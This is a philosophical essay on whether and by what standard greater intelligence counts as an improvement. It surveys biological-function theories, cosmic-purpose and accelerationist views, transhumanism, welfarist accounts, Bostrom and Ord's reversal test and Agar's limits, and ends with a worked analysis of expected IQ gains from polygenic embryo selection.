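Biologists and doctors often speak of functions, and two theories try to explain what they mean without appealing to a designer. One is Christopher Boorse's 1977 account of health. He begins with a reference class, such as women of a certain age. The normal function of an organ or process in that class is its typical contribution to the individual's survival and reproduction. A disease is an internal state that brings some function below the typical range. On this account, whether someone is healthy is a factual question,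 and a person may prefer to be unhealthy, for example if a minor illness keeps him out of a war.

Boorse's theory might apply to memory as follows. Suppose that scores on a memory test have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and that doctors count scores below 30 as abnormal, which is about 2 percent of people. A treatment that takes a patient from 25 to 45 restores normal function. One that takes a healthy person from 50 to 70 does not, and Boorse's theory, which can define disease by a lower limit and needs no upper one, gives no basis for judging whether it is an improvement.

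The norm also moves with the population. Suppose a woman has a score of 40, and everyone else takes a drug that raises the mean to 65. If the spread stayed the same, the lower limit would rise to 45, and she would go from healthy to ill although nothing in her had changed. Boorse could reply that the reference class should cover many generations, but this would only slow the change in the norm.

One could also keep Boorse's goals but drop the typical range, so that any greater contribution to survival and reproduction counted as an improvement, even above the normal level and in other species. But a cleverer person would then count as better off only if the extra intelligence led to a longer life or more children, and these may conflict. In many rich countries, highly educated women have tended to live longer but have fewer children. Even without such a conflict, the standard would be fitness,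 and people already put other goals ahead of fitness whenever they use contraceptives.

### Selected effects

The other theory defines function by history. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. Larry Wright accounted for the difference in 1973 by defining a thing's function as an effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts exist today because our ancestors' hearts pumped blood, not because they made a noise. Ruth Millikan in 1984 and Karen Neander in 1991 developed versions based on natural selection, in which a trait's selected-effect function is the effect for which selection preserved it.

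This is the closest that modern biology comes to a telos. It doesn't depend on anybody's wishes. It allows for failure, because a heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping. It also doesn't depend on what is typical. Millikan's best-known example is the sperm cell, whose function is to fertilise an egg, although almost none do.

The function of intelligence is hard to identify, though, because scientists disagree about why human brains grew larger. Our ancestors may have needed bigger brains to find food, make tools, learn from one another or outmanoeuvre rivals in their own group. If the last explanation is right, a mind serves its function better when it deceives rivals more successfully, but hardly anyone would accept that as what makes a mind better. People who hope biology will supply an acceptable purpose for thinking usually already have one in mind, such as truth or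 happiness, and selection may not have favoured it.

Selection can favour something other than truth. If one rustle in a hundred is a snake, and an animal loses 1,000 units of fitness when bitten and 1 when it jumps away, then over a hundred rustles an animal that always jumps loses 100 units and one that never jumps loses 1,000. Selection therefore favours the animal that treats every rustle as a snake, although it is wrong 99 times out of 100. A defender of truth can reply that jumping is an action, not a belief. A person who correctly believed there was a 1 percent chance of a snake, and knew how much fitness she would lose in each case, would jump as well. She would also be better prepared if those losses changed. Millikan argues along these lines that our ways of forming beliefs survived because they produced true beliefs often enough to be useful.

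Her reply is convincing for beliefs about where the water is, but less so for beliefs that never affected anyone's survival, such as those about distant galaxies or the purpose of life. Where selection did favour true beliefs, it did so because they helped people have descendants. The anxiety and jealousy discussed earlier suggest that the same is true of happiness.

Selected effects also offer little guidance on whether more intelligence is better. A heart that pumped twice as much blood as the body needed would not be a better heart. Selection preserved our ancestors' brains because they did better than the alternatives then available, which sets no highest level of intelligence and gives no reason to want one. A wholly new ability, such as a sense of magnetic direction given to someone in a laboratory, would have no history of selection, so on Millikan's or Neander's theory it would have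 no biological function to serve well or badly. Wright's formula is broader and also gives a function to a doorbell, which is there because it rings. On a broad reading, an AI system might acquire functions from the training that shaped it, since training keeps the changes that produce better results. These functions would differ from ours and give no common scale for comparing the two kinds of mind.

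### A purpose for the universe

Some thinkers find the purpose of human intelligence in the history of the cosmos. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, argued in *The Phenomenon of Man* (1955) that matter tends to become more complex and that consciousness grows with complexity. In his account, atoms led to cells, cells to animals with nervous systems, and these to human beings, whose shared thought now forms a layer around the Earth that he called the noosphere. He expected the noosphere to converge on a final unity, the Omega Point, which he identified with Christ. In 1962 the Vatican warned readers of serious errors in his works.

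Teilhard's proposal has an upper limit, because history ends at Omega. He values greater intelligence as part of a growing union of persons in love, so by his standard a cleverer but lonelier humanity would be going the wrong way. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil gives a similar account centred on machines. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) divides history into six epochs: physics and chemistry, life, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and a final epoch in which intelligence spreads from Earth and puts the matter and energy of the universe to use. Kurzweil writes that evolution moves towards what people have meant by God, with ever more knowledge, beauty and love, but never quite gets there, so this is another purpose with a direction and no final state.

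Both men argue from a trend that is less clear than they suggest. Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that life began near the minimum possible complexity and so had room to spread only upwards. The maximum complexity among living things could then rise over time even if no lineage tended to become more complex, much as a drunk who starts out against a wall will wander away from it. Most organisms are still bacteria. Some animals give up intelligence when it is no longer useful. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a place to settle, attaches itself and then absorbs most of its simple brain. Kurzweil could answer that only one lineage needs to keep getting smarter, since that one will change the rest of the universe. That prediction may be right, but he would be giving up the claim that evolution as a whole is heading towards greater intelligence.

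The British philosopher Nick Land argues that an intelligence devoted to improving itself will outcompete one that serves any other goal, so increasing intelligence is the only goal that will survive in the long run. He therefore rejects the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The purpose he proposes applies to machines at least as much as to people, and it has no upper limit. One difficulty is that a mind that did nothing but improve itself would lose to rivals that also did other useful work. Land can reply that a good self-improver would do as much other work as it needed to keep improving. But even if such minds always won, that would show only that they were the best at competing, not that they were the best in other ways.

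Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022 as a movement for faster technological progress. Its founders, including Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who wrote as Beff Jezos, based it on thermodynamics. They drew on Jeremy England's theory that matter driven by a flow of energy tends to arrange itself to dissipate more energy. From this they inferred that the universe favours larger and smarter civilisations, which can find and use more free energy, and they urged people to follow the will of the universe. They professed no special loyalty to biological minds.

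Dissipating energy is very different from being intelligent. The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses about 20 watts, or roughly 14 watts per kilogram. A kilogram of dry wood that burns up in an hour gives off heat at about 4,400 watts, some 300 times as much. If dissipation were the purpose of intelligence, burning wood would serve it better than thinking. Supporters of e/acc can reply that intelligence dissipates more energy in the end, because a fire soon goes out while a civilisation can find fuel that no fire would reach. This may be true, but intelligence would then be valuable only for the energy it dissipates, and an unintelligent process that dissipated more would be better.

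It is also unclear why anyone should further a physical tendency just because it exists. People resist such tendencies whenever they build a dam or refrigerate food. If physics makes smarter civilisations inevitable, they don't need help, and if it doesn't, the appeal to physics gives no reason to prefer them. Verdon and his allies can instead argue that such civilisations will be good for those who live in them. That is reasonable to debate, but it is an argument about welfare, which doesn't depend on the universe having a purpose.

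### Transhumanist appeals to nature

Hauskeller argued in *Prometheus unbound* (2009) that transhumanists base their views on human nature, even though most present themselves as rejecting nature's authority. In a passage quoted by Vaccari, he says that they and their conservative critics agree that "what we are is relevant for what we ought to do", and differ only about what we are. The critics think we have a fixed nature that we should protect, while transhumanists think our nature consists in overcoming limits, which implies that a person who declined to improve herself would be failing to be fully human.

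Hauskeller's later chapter *Stealing Fire from the Gods (and the Weak)* describes two ideas of nature in transhumanist writing. Nature is both the body that holds us back and the drive to go beyond it. Gregory Stock, for example, calls stealing fire from the gods characteristically human. Having no fixed nature thus becomes both the goal of human beings and the core of their nature. The idea goes back to the biologist Julian Huxley, who in 1957 proposed the word "transhumanism" for the belief that humanity could transcend itself while "man remaining man". Vaccari finds the same tension in a later writer, Ogilvy, who makes enhancement the essence of creatures without a fixed essence, then a few lines later criticises conservatives for believing in an unchanging human nature.

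Early versions of transhumanism held that evolution had a direction. Vaccari notes that the word "transhuman" implies a stage on the way to the posthuman. He also cites Askland's objection that designed changes don't continue evolution in the biologist's sense, because engineers aim at something they value and evolution doesn't.

Many transhumanists would be happy to drop the appeal to nature and simply say that they want longer lives and better memories, but they could then no longer suggest that everyone else ought to want these things too. Vaccari proposes a middle way, which assumes only that persons can choose their values for reasons and plan for the future. Ironically, he notes, if the case for changing ourselves depends on these abilities, they are the one thing we must not change, so transhumanists end up protecting a core of human nature much as conservatives do. This limits which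 changes are acceptable but gives no way to rank the minds that stay within the limit.

Of the purposes in the table, only Teilhard's has a final state that history is supposed to reach. The others that favour more intelligence give it a direction but do not define a best mind at which it would stop.

| Proposal | Purpose of intelligence | Is more intelligence better? | Is there an upper limit? | Does it reach beyond humans? |
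|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | Acting with reason, and contemplation | Yes for understanding; for cleverness, only with good aims | None given | Yes, to the gods |
| Aquinas | Knowing the truth, and finally God | Yes, but love counts for more in the end | No; a better creature is always possible | Yes, to angels |
| Current Catholic teaching | Taking in truth as a whole person | Only if the rest of the person doesn't suffer | None for the search, but human limits matter | Not to AI |
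| Foot and Thompson | Living a human life well | Up to what such a life needs | A level that is enough | Each living kind has its own standard |
| Boorse | Typical contribution to survival and reproduction | Only up to the normal range | No verdict above normal | Each species has its own norm |
| Wright, Millikan and Neander | The effect that explains why intelligence exists | Only if it serves that effect | None given | Yes, to other animals and perhaps trained machines |
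| Teilhard | Union at the Omega Point | Yes, with growing love | Yes, Omega | It concerns humanity as a whole |
| Kurzweil | Filling the universe with intelligence | Yes | An ideal never quite reached | Yes, to machines |
| Land | Improving itself | Yes | None | Yes, to machines |
| Effective accelerationism | Finding and using more energy | Yes, as a means | Only the energy available | Yes, to any kind of mind |

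## Standards of improvement without a natural purpose

A person who accepts none of these purposes still needs a standard for calling a change in a mind an improvement. Most defenders of enhancement base that standard on the lives people lead or the plans they make. Even the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who opposes making people far more intelligent than anyone is now, appeals to what human beings value rather than to a natural purpose.

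### Well-being as the standard

Julian Savulescu, Anders Sandberg and Guy Kahane introduced the welfarist account in 2011. It judges a change by its effect on a person's chance of a good life. They distinguish increasing a capacity, such as eyesight or intelligence, from improving a life, and think ethical debate should be about improving lives. As Hirsch (2025) explains in a critical study, they class any state of body or mind that lowers the chance of a good life as a disability, whether or not it is normal. On this account, most medical treatments are enhancements, but an extra 20 points of IQ is an enhancement only if it makes the person's life likely to go better.

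"Chance" here refers to expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a student and a former soldier both have a well-being of 60 on a scale of 100, and a memory drug works well 70 percent of the time. The student's well-being rises to 70 if the drug works and falls to 55 if it fails, so her expected well-being is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 55 = 65.5. The soldier needs a good memory less and has worse things to remember, so his well-being rises only to 62 if the drug works and falls to 40 if it fails, for an expected 55.4. The drug is therefore an enhancement for the student but not for the soldier, whose expected well-being it lowers.

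The best level of an ability can also vary with circumstances. In the next example, which uses invented numbers, greater intelligence gives a woman more interesting work wherever she lives, but in a remote village it also leaves her with fewer people to talk to.

| IQ | Well-being in the village | Well-being in a university town |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 60 |
| 120 | 66 | 68 |
| 140 | 63 | 74 |
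| 160 | 55 | 77 |

Of these four levels, 120 is best in the village and 160 is best in the town. If a woman with an IQ of 120 moved to the town, a treatment that added 20 points would change from a harm to an enhancement, although her mind had not changed. A good internet connection might have helped her as much as the move. The welfarist account can therefore favour changing the circumstances instead of the mind, and it identifies no level of intelligence that is best for everyone.

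Savulescu and his colleagues think that more intelligence would help many people now. According to Hirsch, they argue that adding 10 points for many people with IQs between 70 and 80 would do more good than adding 10 points for a few people with IQs of 60, even if only the smaller group counted as patients. They reason that technologically advanced societies exclude people with low scores from many jobs and other options. This argument depends on how those societies organise work, and it would be weaker in a society with more jobs for such people.

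Hirsch mainly objects that Savulescu and his colleagues never define well-being. If it depends on a person's own attitudes, nobody can classify a treatment as an enhancement without consulting the person who will have it. If it depends on how well a human body and mind function, doctors can generalise, but they may overrule what the patient wants. She also points out that a good life may not be high in well-being, as when someone gives up her own comfort to help others. She concludes that their account is more useful as a source of reasons for and against an intervention than as a definition of enhancement.

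Defenders can reply that the main theories of well-being usually agree in practice. They all imply, for instance, that relieving severe pain is a benefit. They are more likely to disagree about a treatment that deepened someone's understanding but made her less cheerful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on enhancement notes that such trade-offs are normal, because biomedical treatments alter particular capacities rather than whole persons.

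### Abilities useful for almost any plan

Parents and governments often have to choose without knowing how someone will want to live. In *From Chance to Choice* (2000), Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler argued that some abilities are general-purpose means, which help people carry out almost any plan of life. These resemble John Rawls's primary goods, which a rational person wants whatever else she wants, and among which Rawls included intelligence and imagination. A nurse, a carpenter and a nun have different plans, but all three need to remember what they were told earlier in the day. A treatment for forgetfulness could help each of them without anyone having to decide which of them lives best.

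No ability can help with every conceivable plan, because one such plan is to live without that ability. Leike and Hutter gave a similar example, an environment that rewards an agent only for doing nothing. An ability can therefore be all-purpose only across the plans that people are likely to have, so the weight given to each plan depends on human life as it is.

Hauskeller doubts that even a better memory or more control over one's life would benefit everyone. A victim of violence may want to remember less, and a person who can arrange most of their life may find the rest harder to bear. One could reply that people don't have to use an ability. That is true of mental arithmetic, but people can't always stop themselves from remembering.

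A better reply is that the claim is about probability. Suppose a stronger memory adds 5 points to a person's success in 90 out of 100 possible plans and subtracts 10 points in the other 10. Someone whose plan is still unknown, and equally likely to be any of these, gains an average of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5 points. This is a good argument for giving a young child a better memory, but not for giving one to a fifty-year-old woman who knows that her plan is one of the 10 it would harm.

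Another objection is that intelligence is useful mainly for getting ahead of other people. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, quote Søren Holm, who wondered what the status of Eton, Oxford and Cambridge would be if everyone could go there, and Kean Birch, who argued that if all parents raised their children's intelligence, the outcome would be the same as if none had. But only part of the advantage of intelligence comes from competition. Bostrom and Ord find it odd that people who welcome better education for everyone would see no value in better brains for everyone.

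If an ability is useful for almost any purpose, then having more of it is an improvement, at least near present levels, but this doesn't determine a best level. A carpenter might gain a good deal from remembering twice as many measurements but nothing from remembering a million.

### The reversal test

Many people think raising human intelligence would make the world worse, even if the method were medically safe. They fear that cleverer people would be more easily bored, more competitive or better at inventing weapons. Bostrom and Ord suspect some of this opposition comes from status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs.

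Bostrom and Ord cite a study of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. The researchers asked both groups to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the reliable supply, 60.2 percent preferred what they already had, and only 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group was getting. In the group with the unreliable supply, 58.3 percent preferred to keep it, and only 5.8 percent chose the reliable one. Bostrom and Ord accept that one can explain away any single result of this kind. In another experiment, for example, about 90 percent of students declined to swap a mug or a chocolate bar they had received at random, but they may have grown fond of it, which wouldn't be irrational. The case for a widespread bias toward the status quo depends on many such studies together.

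Bostrom and Ord designed the reversal test to detect status quo bias in moral arguments. It applies to anything that varies by degree, such as intelligence, height or lifespan. If someone thinks a change in one direction would have bad consequences overall, the test is to consider whether a change in the opposite direction would also be bad. If they think both would be bad, they have to explain why the present level can't be improved. If they have no explanation, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

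Few people who oppose raising intelligence want to lower it. Someone who opposes both is committed to the view that human intelligence is now at a local optimum, or peak. Bostrom and Ord find this implausible without further argument, because most points on a curve are not peaks. If intelligence had 100 possible levels and the curve had three peaks, a randomly chosen level would have a 3 percent chance of being a peak.

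The US President's Council on Bioethics came close to applying the test to itself. In its report *Beyond Therapy*, it described possible problems with much longer lives and wondered whether people already live too long. It said it wouldn't want to shorten the average life, but it didn't regard the present average as ideal. Bostrom and Ord answer that if the council thinks both longer and shorter lives would be worse, it must explain why. Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks people should be open to what they haven't chosen. He may pass the test, because he seems to believe that parents should have less influence over their children's traits than they do now, so he isn't defending the present level.

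The comparison with a random level is weakened by the fact that people often adapt their surroundings to the present level of a trait, which can make that level a local optimum. Bostrom and Ord give the example of making everyone four inches taller, which would bring no obvious benefit and would leave people with clothes, vehicles and buildings that were too small. Making everyone four inches shorter would cause similar trouble. The present height is convenient because people have built their surroundings to suit it, and the same might be true to some extent of intelligence.

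### How someone could defend the present level

Bostrom and Ord consider four ways of defending the present level of intelligence, one of which is that evolution has already found the best level. They accept this argument for the size of the heart relative to the body, because the heart does the same job now as in prehistory. They reject it for intelligence, for much the same reasons that let a proposal pass the evolutionary optimality challenge.

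Another defence is that the change itself would be too disruptive. The United States might be right to keep its units even though few people doubt that the metric system is better. If children became much quicker learners, schools would need new curricula, some games would become too easy, and ordinary parents might struggle with brilliant children. Bostrom and Ord answer that the disruption would happen only once, while the benefits would be permanent. They add that schools often rewrite their curricula for trivial reasons, and that clever children already grow up with less clever parents. This seems right about moderate gains, though how long the benefits take to outweigh the disruption depends on the size of both.

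Opponents can also argue that even if the present level of intelligence is not a peak, moving away from it might do enormous harm. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty supports the present level only if the expected harm is greater than the expected benefit. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe couldn't have foreseen medicine, literature or humour. One might add that it couldn't have foreseen nuclear weapons either, and that we are judging its choice by our own values. Bostrom and Ord also argue that greater intelligence could protect people from pandemics and other dangers, so keeping it at its present level has risks too.

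The remaining defence appeals to a person-affecting view, on which we ought to benefit people who exist or will exist anyway, but have no general duty to create people with better lives. Bostrom and Ord reply that almost everyone would think it foolish to lower their own intelligence by eating lead paint. If becoming slightly less intelligent would be bad for someone, then either becoming slightly more intelligent would be good for them or they have to explain why their current level is best.

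Bostrom and Ord concede that a very large change might turn someone into a different person, which could be bad for the original person, though they point out that nobody thinks it bad for children to grow up. They also admit that the reversal test is less decisive for large changes, because a wide range of intelligence levels is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum.

### The double reversal test

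Bostrom and Ord devised the double reversal test partly to deal with transition costs and effects on persons. They imagine that a poison nobody can remove gets into the water supply. It will cause mild brain damage, but scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for it. If the poison takes 5 points from an average ability of 100, the therapy adds 5 and keeps the average at 100. Most people would accept the therapy.

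Many years later, the poison is about to disappear. If people do nothing, their ability will rise to 105, because the therapy is permanent. They could stay at 100 by pouring new poison into the water or having brain surgery, but Bostrom and Ord think this would be absurd. They argue that if letting ability rise to 105 is better than keeping it at 100, there is strong reason to think that raising it from 100 to 105 would also be good where nobody had poisoned the water.

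The example separates two meanings of the status quo, the present level and whatever happens if nobody interferes. People have to interfere to keep the level from falling when the poison arrives, and again to keep it from rising when the poison leaves. Someone who wants the therapy at the start but no new poison at the end can't be following a simple rule to keep the level fixed or to leave nature alone. Bostrom and Ord hold that the final judgement already takes account of evolution, transition costs, risk and effects on persons, since anyone who thought these made a level of 105 worse than 100 ought to want the level kept down.

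Part of the absurdity may come from the method, because poisoning people is repulsive whatever level of intelligence results. A fairer version would let people return to 100 harmlessly, for instance by not renewing a pill. Most would probably still prefer to keep the 5 points, so the argument still holds, though with less force than in the original story. There is also a moral difference between letting ability rise and raising it deliberately. Bostrom and Ord allow that this might matter to someone who doesn't judge actions only by their consequences.

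Inequality is harder to handle in this way. If only the rich could afford an enhancement, Bostrom and Ord would ask whether the world would be better if the rich suffered slight brain damage. Few people would say yes, so objectors must explain why the rich now have the best level of ability. But the question is less effective when asked about a person of average welfare. Making her better or worse off would create inequality, so her current welfare is a local optimum for equality.

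### A reasonable preference for what exists

Steve Clarke (2016, *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*) argues that the reversal test needs modification, that it has a narrower use than Bostrom and Ord think, and that they overlooked one way of meeting the burden of proof. Other philosophers question whether favouring the status quo is always irrational.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a kind of conservatism about value, arguing that people have reason to keep a valuable thing even when they could replace it with something somewhat better. For example, a museum that melted down a fine old statue to make a slightly finer one would have failed to value the statue it had. Jacob Nebel developed this idea in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015) and concluded that a bias towards the status quo can sometimes be fully rational.

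Opponents of enhancement can defend the present level without claiming that it is a peak. Suppose someone gives what already exists 3 points of extra weight, so she accepts a change only if it adds more than 3 points of value. If the present value is 100, she will reject a change to 102 or 98. She has a reason for her preference, but she doesn't believe the present level is a local optimum, because she knows that 102 is higher than 100.

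Her rule has the odd result that she would reject two 2-point improvements if they came one after the other but accept them together. It also doesn't apply easily to intelligence, because Cohen wanted to protect particular valuable things, and a woman whose memory improves still exists afterwards, as do her friends and her work. If people in the poisoned-water story would feel no loss when their ability rose to 105, the extra weight they give to the old level can't be large. The argument is stronger when a change would destroy something a person loves.

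The reversal test therefore can't show that higher intelligence would be good or identify an optimum. But it exposes a gap in arguments that list the dangers of raising intelligence without saying why those dangers don't also count in favour of lowering it. For example, anyone who opposes raising intelligence because it would lead to more destructive weapons should at least consider whether lowering it slightly would make people safer.

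### Agar's defence of limits

Agar accepts enhancement up to a point. Blackford (2021) explains in *Destiny and Desire* that Agar defines moderate enhancement as improving significant abilities to levels within or close to what is now possible for human beings, and radical enhancement as improving them to levels far beyond that range. His benchmarks include Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who lived from 1875 to 1997. A drug that made an ordinary runner as fast as an Olympic finalist would be a moderate enhancement, while an implant that let her keep up with a cheetah would be a radical one.

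In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), Agar contrasts two ways of valuing an enhancement. By the objective ideal, its value depends on how much it increases an ability, so a tenfold gain in memory is worth more than a twofold one. By the anthropocentric ideal, people judge the gain by human standards, and a larger one may be worth less. Someone who enjoys climbing a mountain on foot might welcome stronger legs, but if they became so strong that she reached the top in a minute, she would lose most of what she valued in the climb. Agar thinks radical cognitive enhancement could have a similar effect on friendships, experiences and achievements that matter to us because of the kind of minds we have.

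The argument is weaker where people value only the result. A patient who needs a new antibiotic doesn't care whether the chemist found the search rewarding. Agar can answer that external tools often supply the result without changing anyone's mind, just as a telescope lets an astronomer see distant galaxies with ordinary eyes. This answer doesn't settle what to do about problems that people couldn't understand even with the best tools.

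*Human Enhancement and the Story of Job*, which Agar wrote with Johnny McDonald, draws on the biblical story in which Job loses his ten children and God later gives him ten more. Job ends up with as many children as before, but no loving father would think that the new ones made up for the dead. Radical cognitive enhancement might likewise replace a woman's interests and attachments with ones that were richer by some impartial measure, and she could reasonably refuse the exchange.

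Job would go on missing his first children, whereas the enhanced woman might not miss her old life. This difference doesn't make the exchange acceptable, since a drug that made Job forget his children wouldn't have repaired his loss. A better objection to Agar's argument is that enhancement need not end her attachments. Parents love children whose minds are much simpler than theirs, and a woman who became far more intelligent might still love her husband. The argument depends on how much of her old life would survive enhancement, which nobody knows.

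Blackford doubts that all human beings share the human standards Agar relies on. People everywhere care about their children and the safety of their society, but beyond that they disagree about what makes a life good. Some dislike human limits, and a person can value many human things without valuing being human. Blackford also finds some of Agar's predictions speculative, such as that people who no longer aged would be terrified of accidents. He thinks most of Agar's case depends on the fact that a radical change would alter the values by which people judge it.

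### Judging a radical change by present values

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it and it changes what she cares about. Radical enhancement would probably be transformative. Suppose a woman scores her choices from 0 to 100, first by her present values and then by those she would have after the enhancement.

| Choice | Score by her present values | Score by her later values |
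|---|---|---|
| Stay as she is | 70 | 40 |
| Radical enhancement | 50 | 90 |

By her present values she should stay as she is, but if she goes ahead she will be glad she did. Adding the columns gives 140 points for enhancement and 110 for staying as she is, but this favours enhancement only if both sets of values deserve equal weight and a point means the same in each. Her later satisfaction is also poor evidence that she chose well, because a treatment could make her satisfied whatever else it did to her.

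Blackford thinks people have no real alternative to choosing by their present desires and values. This still leaves room for change, because those values usually include some openness to it. Children want to grow up even though they sense they will care about different things, and people become parents, doctors and soldiers knowing that it will change them. Societies have also gained from changes that earlier generations would have prevented if they had foreseen them, such as the weakening of many sexual taboos.

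Someone who decides to become a doctor can watch doctors at work and ask them what it is like, but nobody has yet undergone radical enhancement, so there is no one to ask. Blackford compares radical enhancement to a risky adventure, so he wants people to approach it in moderate steps, stopping after each to see how it turned out. He also wants any enhancement to preserve the empathy between people on which their societies depend.

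Small steps can still add up to a large change. If each generation could remember 10 percent more names than the one before, the tenth would remember about 2.6 times as many as people do now. Each generation might approve of its own step even if the first would have rejected the final result. Agar could call this a slow way of losing what we value, and Blackford could answer that our ancestors might have said the same about us. Checking the effects of each step before taking the next helps people notice illness or social conflict. It is less useful for detecting a change in values, because the people checking have already changed.

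### Whether these standards bring a purpose back

The welfarist account can reintroduce a telos through its theory of well-being. In *Perfectionism* (1993), Thomas Hurka argued that the best human life develops the properties central to human nature, including the ability to form beliefs and act on reasons. He abandoned the older idea that people naturally strive towards this perfection, and he offered his theory as an account of the good life, not of well-being. But a welfarist who adopted it as a theory of well-being would judge minds by a teleological standard, which would face much the same difficulties as Aristotle's and Foot's.

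Theories that base well-being on pleasure or desire don't obviously require human beings to have a natural purpose. If well-being is pleasure, a treatment improves a woman's life by making it more pleasant, whatever human beings are for. If well-being is getting what one wants, the relevant purposes are her own. A theory that lists goods such as knowledge and friendship doesn't require a natural purpose either, unless its defenders justify those goods by saying that they fulfil human nature.

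These theories can imply different verdicts on the same change. Suppose a treatment gives a mathematician a much deeper understanding of her subject but makes her slightly less happy. On the pleasure theory, her life is worse. On the desire theory, the answer depends on whether she wants understanding more than happiness. On Hurka's theory, the gain in understanding is good for its own sake, and the lost pleasure as such has no weight.

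Standards that don't assume a natural purpose can count a change as an enhancement when many people would refuse to call it an improvement. The clearest example is a drug that makes people content with very little. It could lower their intelligence and still count as an enhancement on the pleasure theory, and perhaps on the desire theory if it left them with only a few simple desires. Those who object may think a human mind ought to do more than feel content, which comes close to giving it a purpose. But they may only be judging by their present desires, which include wanting to understand things and to have real friends.

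Agar's anthropocentric ideal can also be read in two ways. If he means that people should value certain experiences because they are human, his standard resembles a telos. If he means only that most people do value them, the standard depends on human attitudes, and anyone whose attitudes differ can reject it. Blackford prefers to appeal to values that a writer and his readers happen to share. He applies the same reasoning to the writer Ted Chu's proposal that humanity create "cosmic beings" to carry evolution forward after us. Blackford argues that people have no obligation to adopt this goal unless it serves something they already care about.

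## Embryo selection for intelligence judged by each standard

Couples using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can already pay a company to rank their embryos by predicted intelligence, then ask the clinic to transfer the highest-ranked one. Stein (2026), in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*, describes one such company, Herasight, which screens embryos for height, longevity and IQ as well as disease. A competitor, Nucleus Genomics, advertised in the New York subway with the slogan "Have Your Best Baby". Whether the highest-ranked embryo would grow into a better child depends on the standard used.

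### How an embryo gets its score

A laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo and reads its DNA at many positions. Researchers have already compared the DNA of hundreds of thousands of adults with their results on reasoning tests or their years of schooling, and estimated how much each common genetic variant goes with a higher or lower result. The polygenic score adds up these small associations:

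score = Σ (weight of variant) × (number of copies, 0, 1 or 2).

If a variant is associated with 0.03 extra IQ points per copy, an embryo with two copies gets 0.06 points from it. According to MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026), the Nucleus model for intelligence uses about seven million variants.

A genetic variant can correlate with high test scores without making anyone more intelligent. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* explains that some of the accuracy of polygenic scores comes from predicting a person's ancestry, or the parents' genes and therefore the home they provide. That part of the accuracy doesn't help a couple choose among their own embryos, which all have the same ancestry and parents. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* points out that companies therefore need to test their scores on pairs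 of siblings.

### The expected gain

Suppose a score explains 10 percent of the variance in IQ. The standard deviation of IQ is 15, so its variance is 225, and the score's predictions have a variance of 22.5. Their spread across the population is the square root of that, or 4.7 points. Genetic variance among siblings is about half that of the population, so the spread among one couple's embryos is √11.25, or about 3.4 points. In general, the expected gain over an average embryo is

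gain = m(n) × 15 × r / √2,

where r² is the share of variance explained and m(n) is how far the best of n random draws from a normal curve lies above the mean, in standard deviations.

| Embryos | m(n) | Expected gain if the score explains 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.9 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.9 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.2 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.4 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 10.9 points |

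A more accurate polygenic score increases the gain more than a larger batch of embryos does. Quadrupling the variance the score explains doubles the gain, while going from 10 embryos to 1,000 only slightly more than doubles it. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) gives a range of three to eight viable embryos for a typical IVF cycle, with a median of five. The number falls with the woman's age, since about 35 percent of embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes when she is 35, and 60 percent when she is 40.

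The real gain is smaller, partly because the best embryo may not implant. If each transfer has a 60 percent chance of leading to a birth, and a couple with five embryos transfers them in order of score until one succeeds, the expected gain falls from 3.9 points to about 2.6. If the score is also 12 percent weaker within families than in the population, the gain falls to 2.3. Karavani and colleagues show that giving equal weight to T unrelated traits divides the gain in each by √T, so a couple who also selected for three other traits would get half the gain in IQ.

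### Published estimates and advertised ones

In 2019, Karavani and colleagues simulated the embryos of 500 couples, because real embryos would have taken years to grow up. They used the genomes of 919 young Greek men whose cognitive ability was known. The polygenic score they used explained 4.3 percent of the variance in IQ.

The newest validation is much more favourable. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* tested a score on 4,642 pairs of adult siblings in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. The score explained 16.4 percent of the variance on a short reasoning test and kept about 88 percent of its strength within families. The within-family association was 0.355 before any correction for measurement error. The estimate is 0.448 after correcting for the measurement error of short tests and combining the result with one from a group of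 American children. The table below shows the gains from the formula with each number used as r.

| Estimate | Top of 5 embryos | Top of 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 | 2.5 points | 3 points |
| Newest validation, test as taken | 4.4 points | 5.8 points |
| Newest validation, adjusted for test error | 5.5 points | 7.3 points |
| Nucleus, 2026 | about 5 points | about 7 points |

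The adjustment is reasonable in principle, because parents care about ability, not luck on a short test. But it makes the gain about a quarter larger, and the size of the adjustment depends on how unreliable the researchers assume the test is. The score is a commercial product, and its makers have kept part of the method secret, so other scientists can't rebuild the score to check it. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025) found a larger loss of accuracy within families in another dataset. The validation study found that the correlation was 64 percent as strong among African American children, which would cut a gain of 5.5 points to about 3.5.

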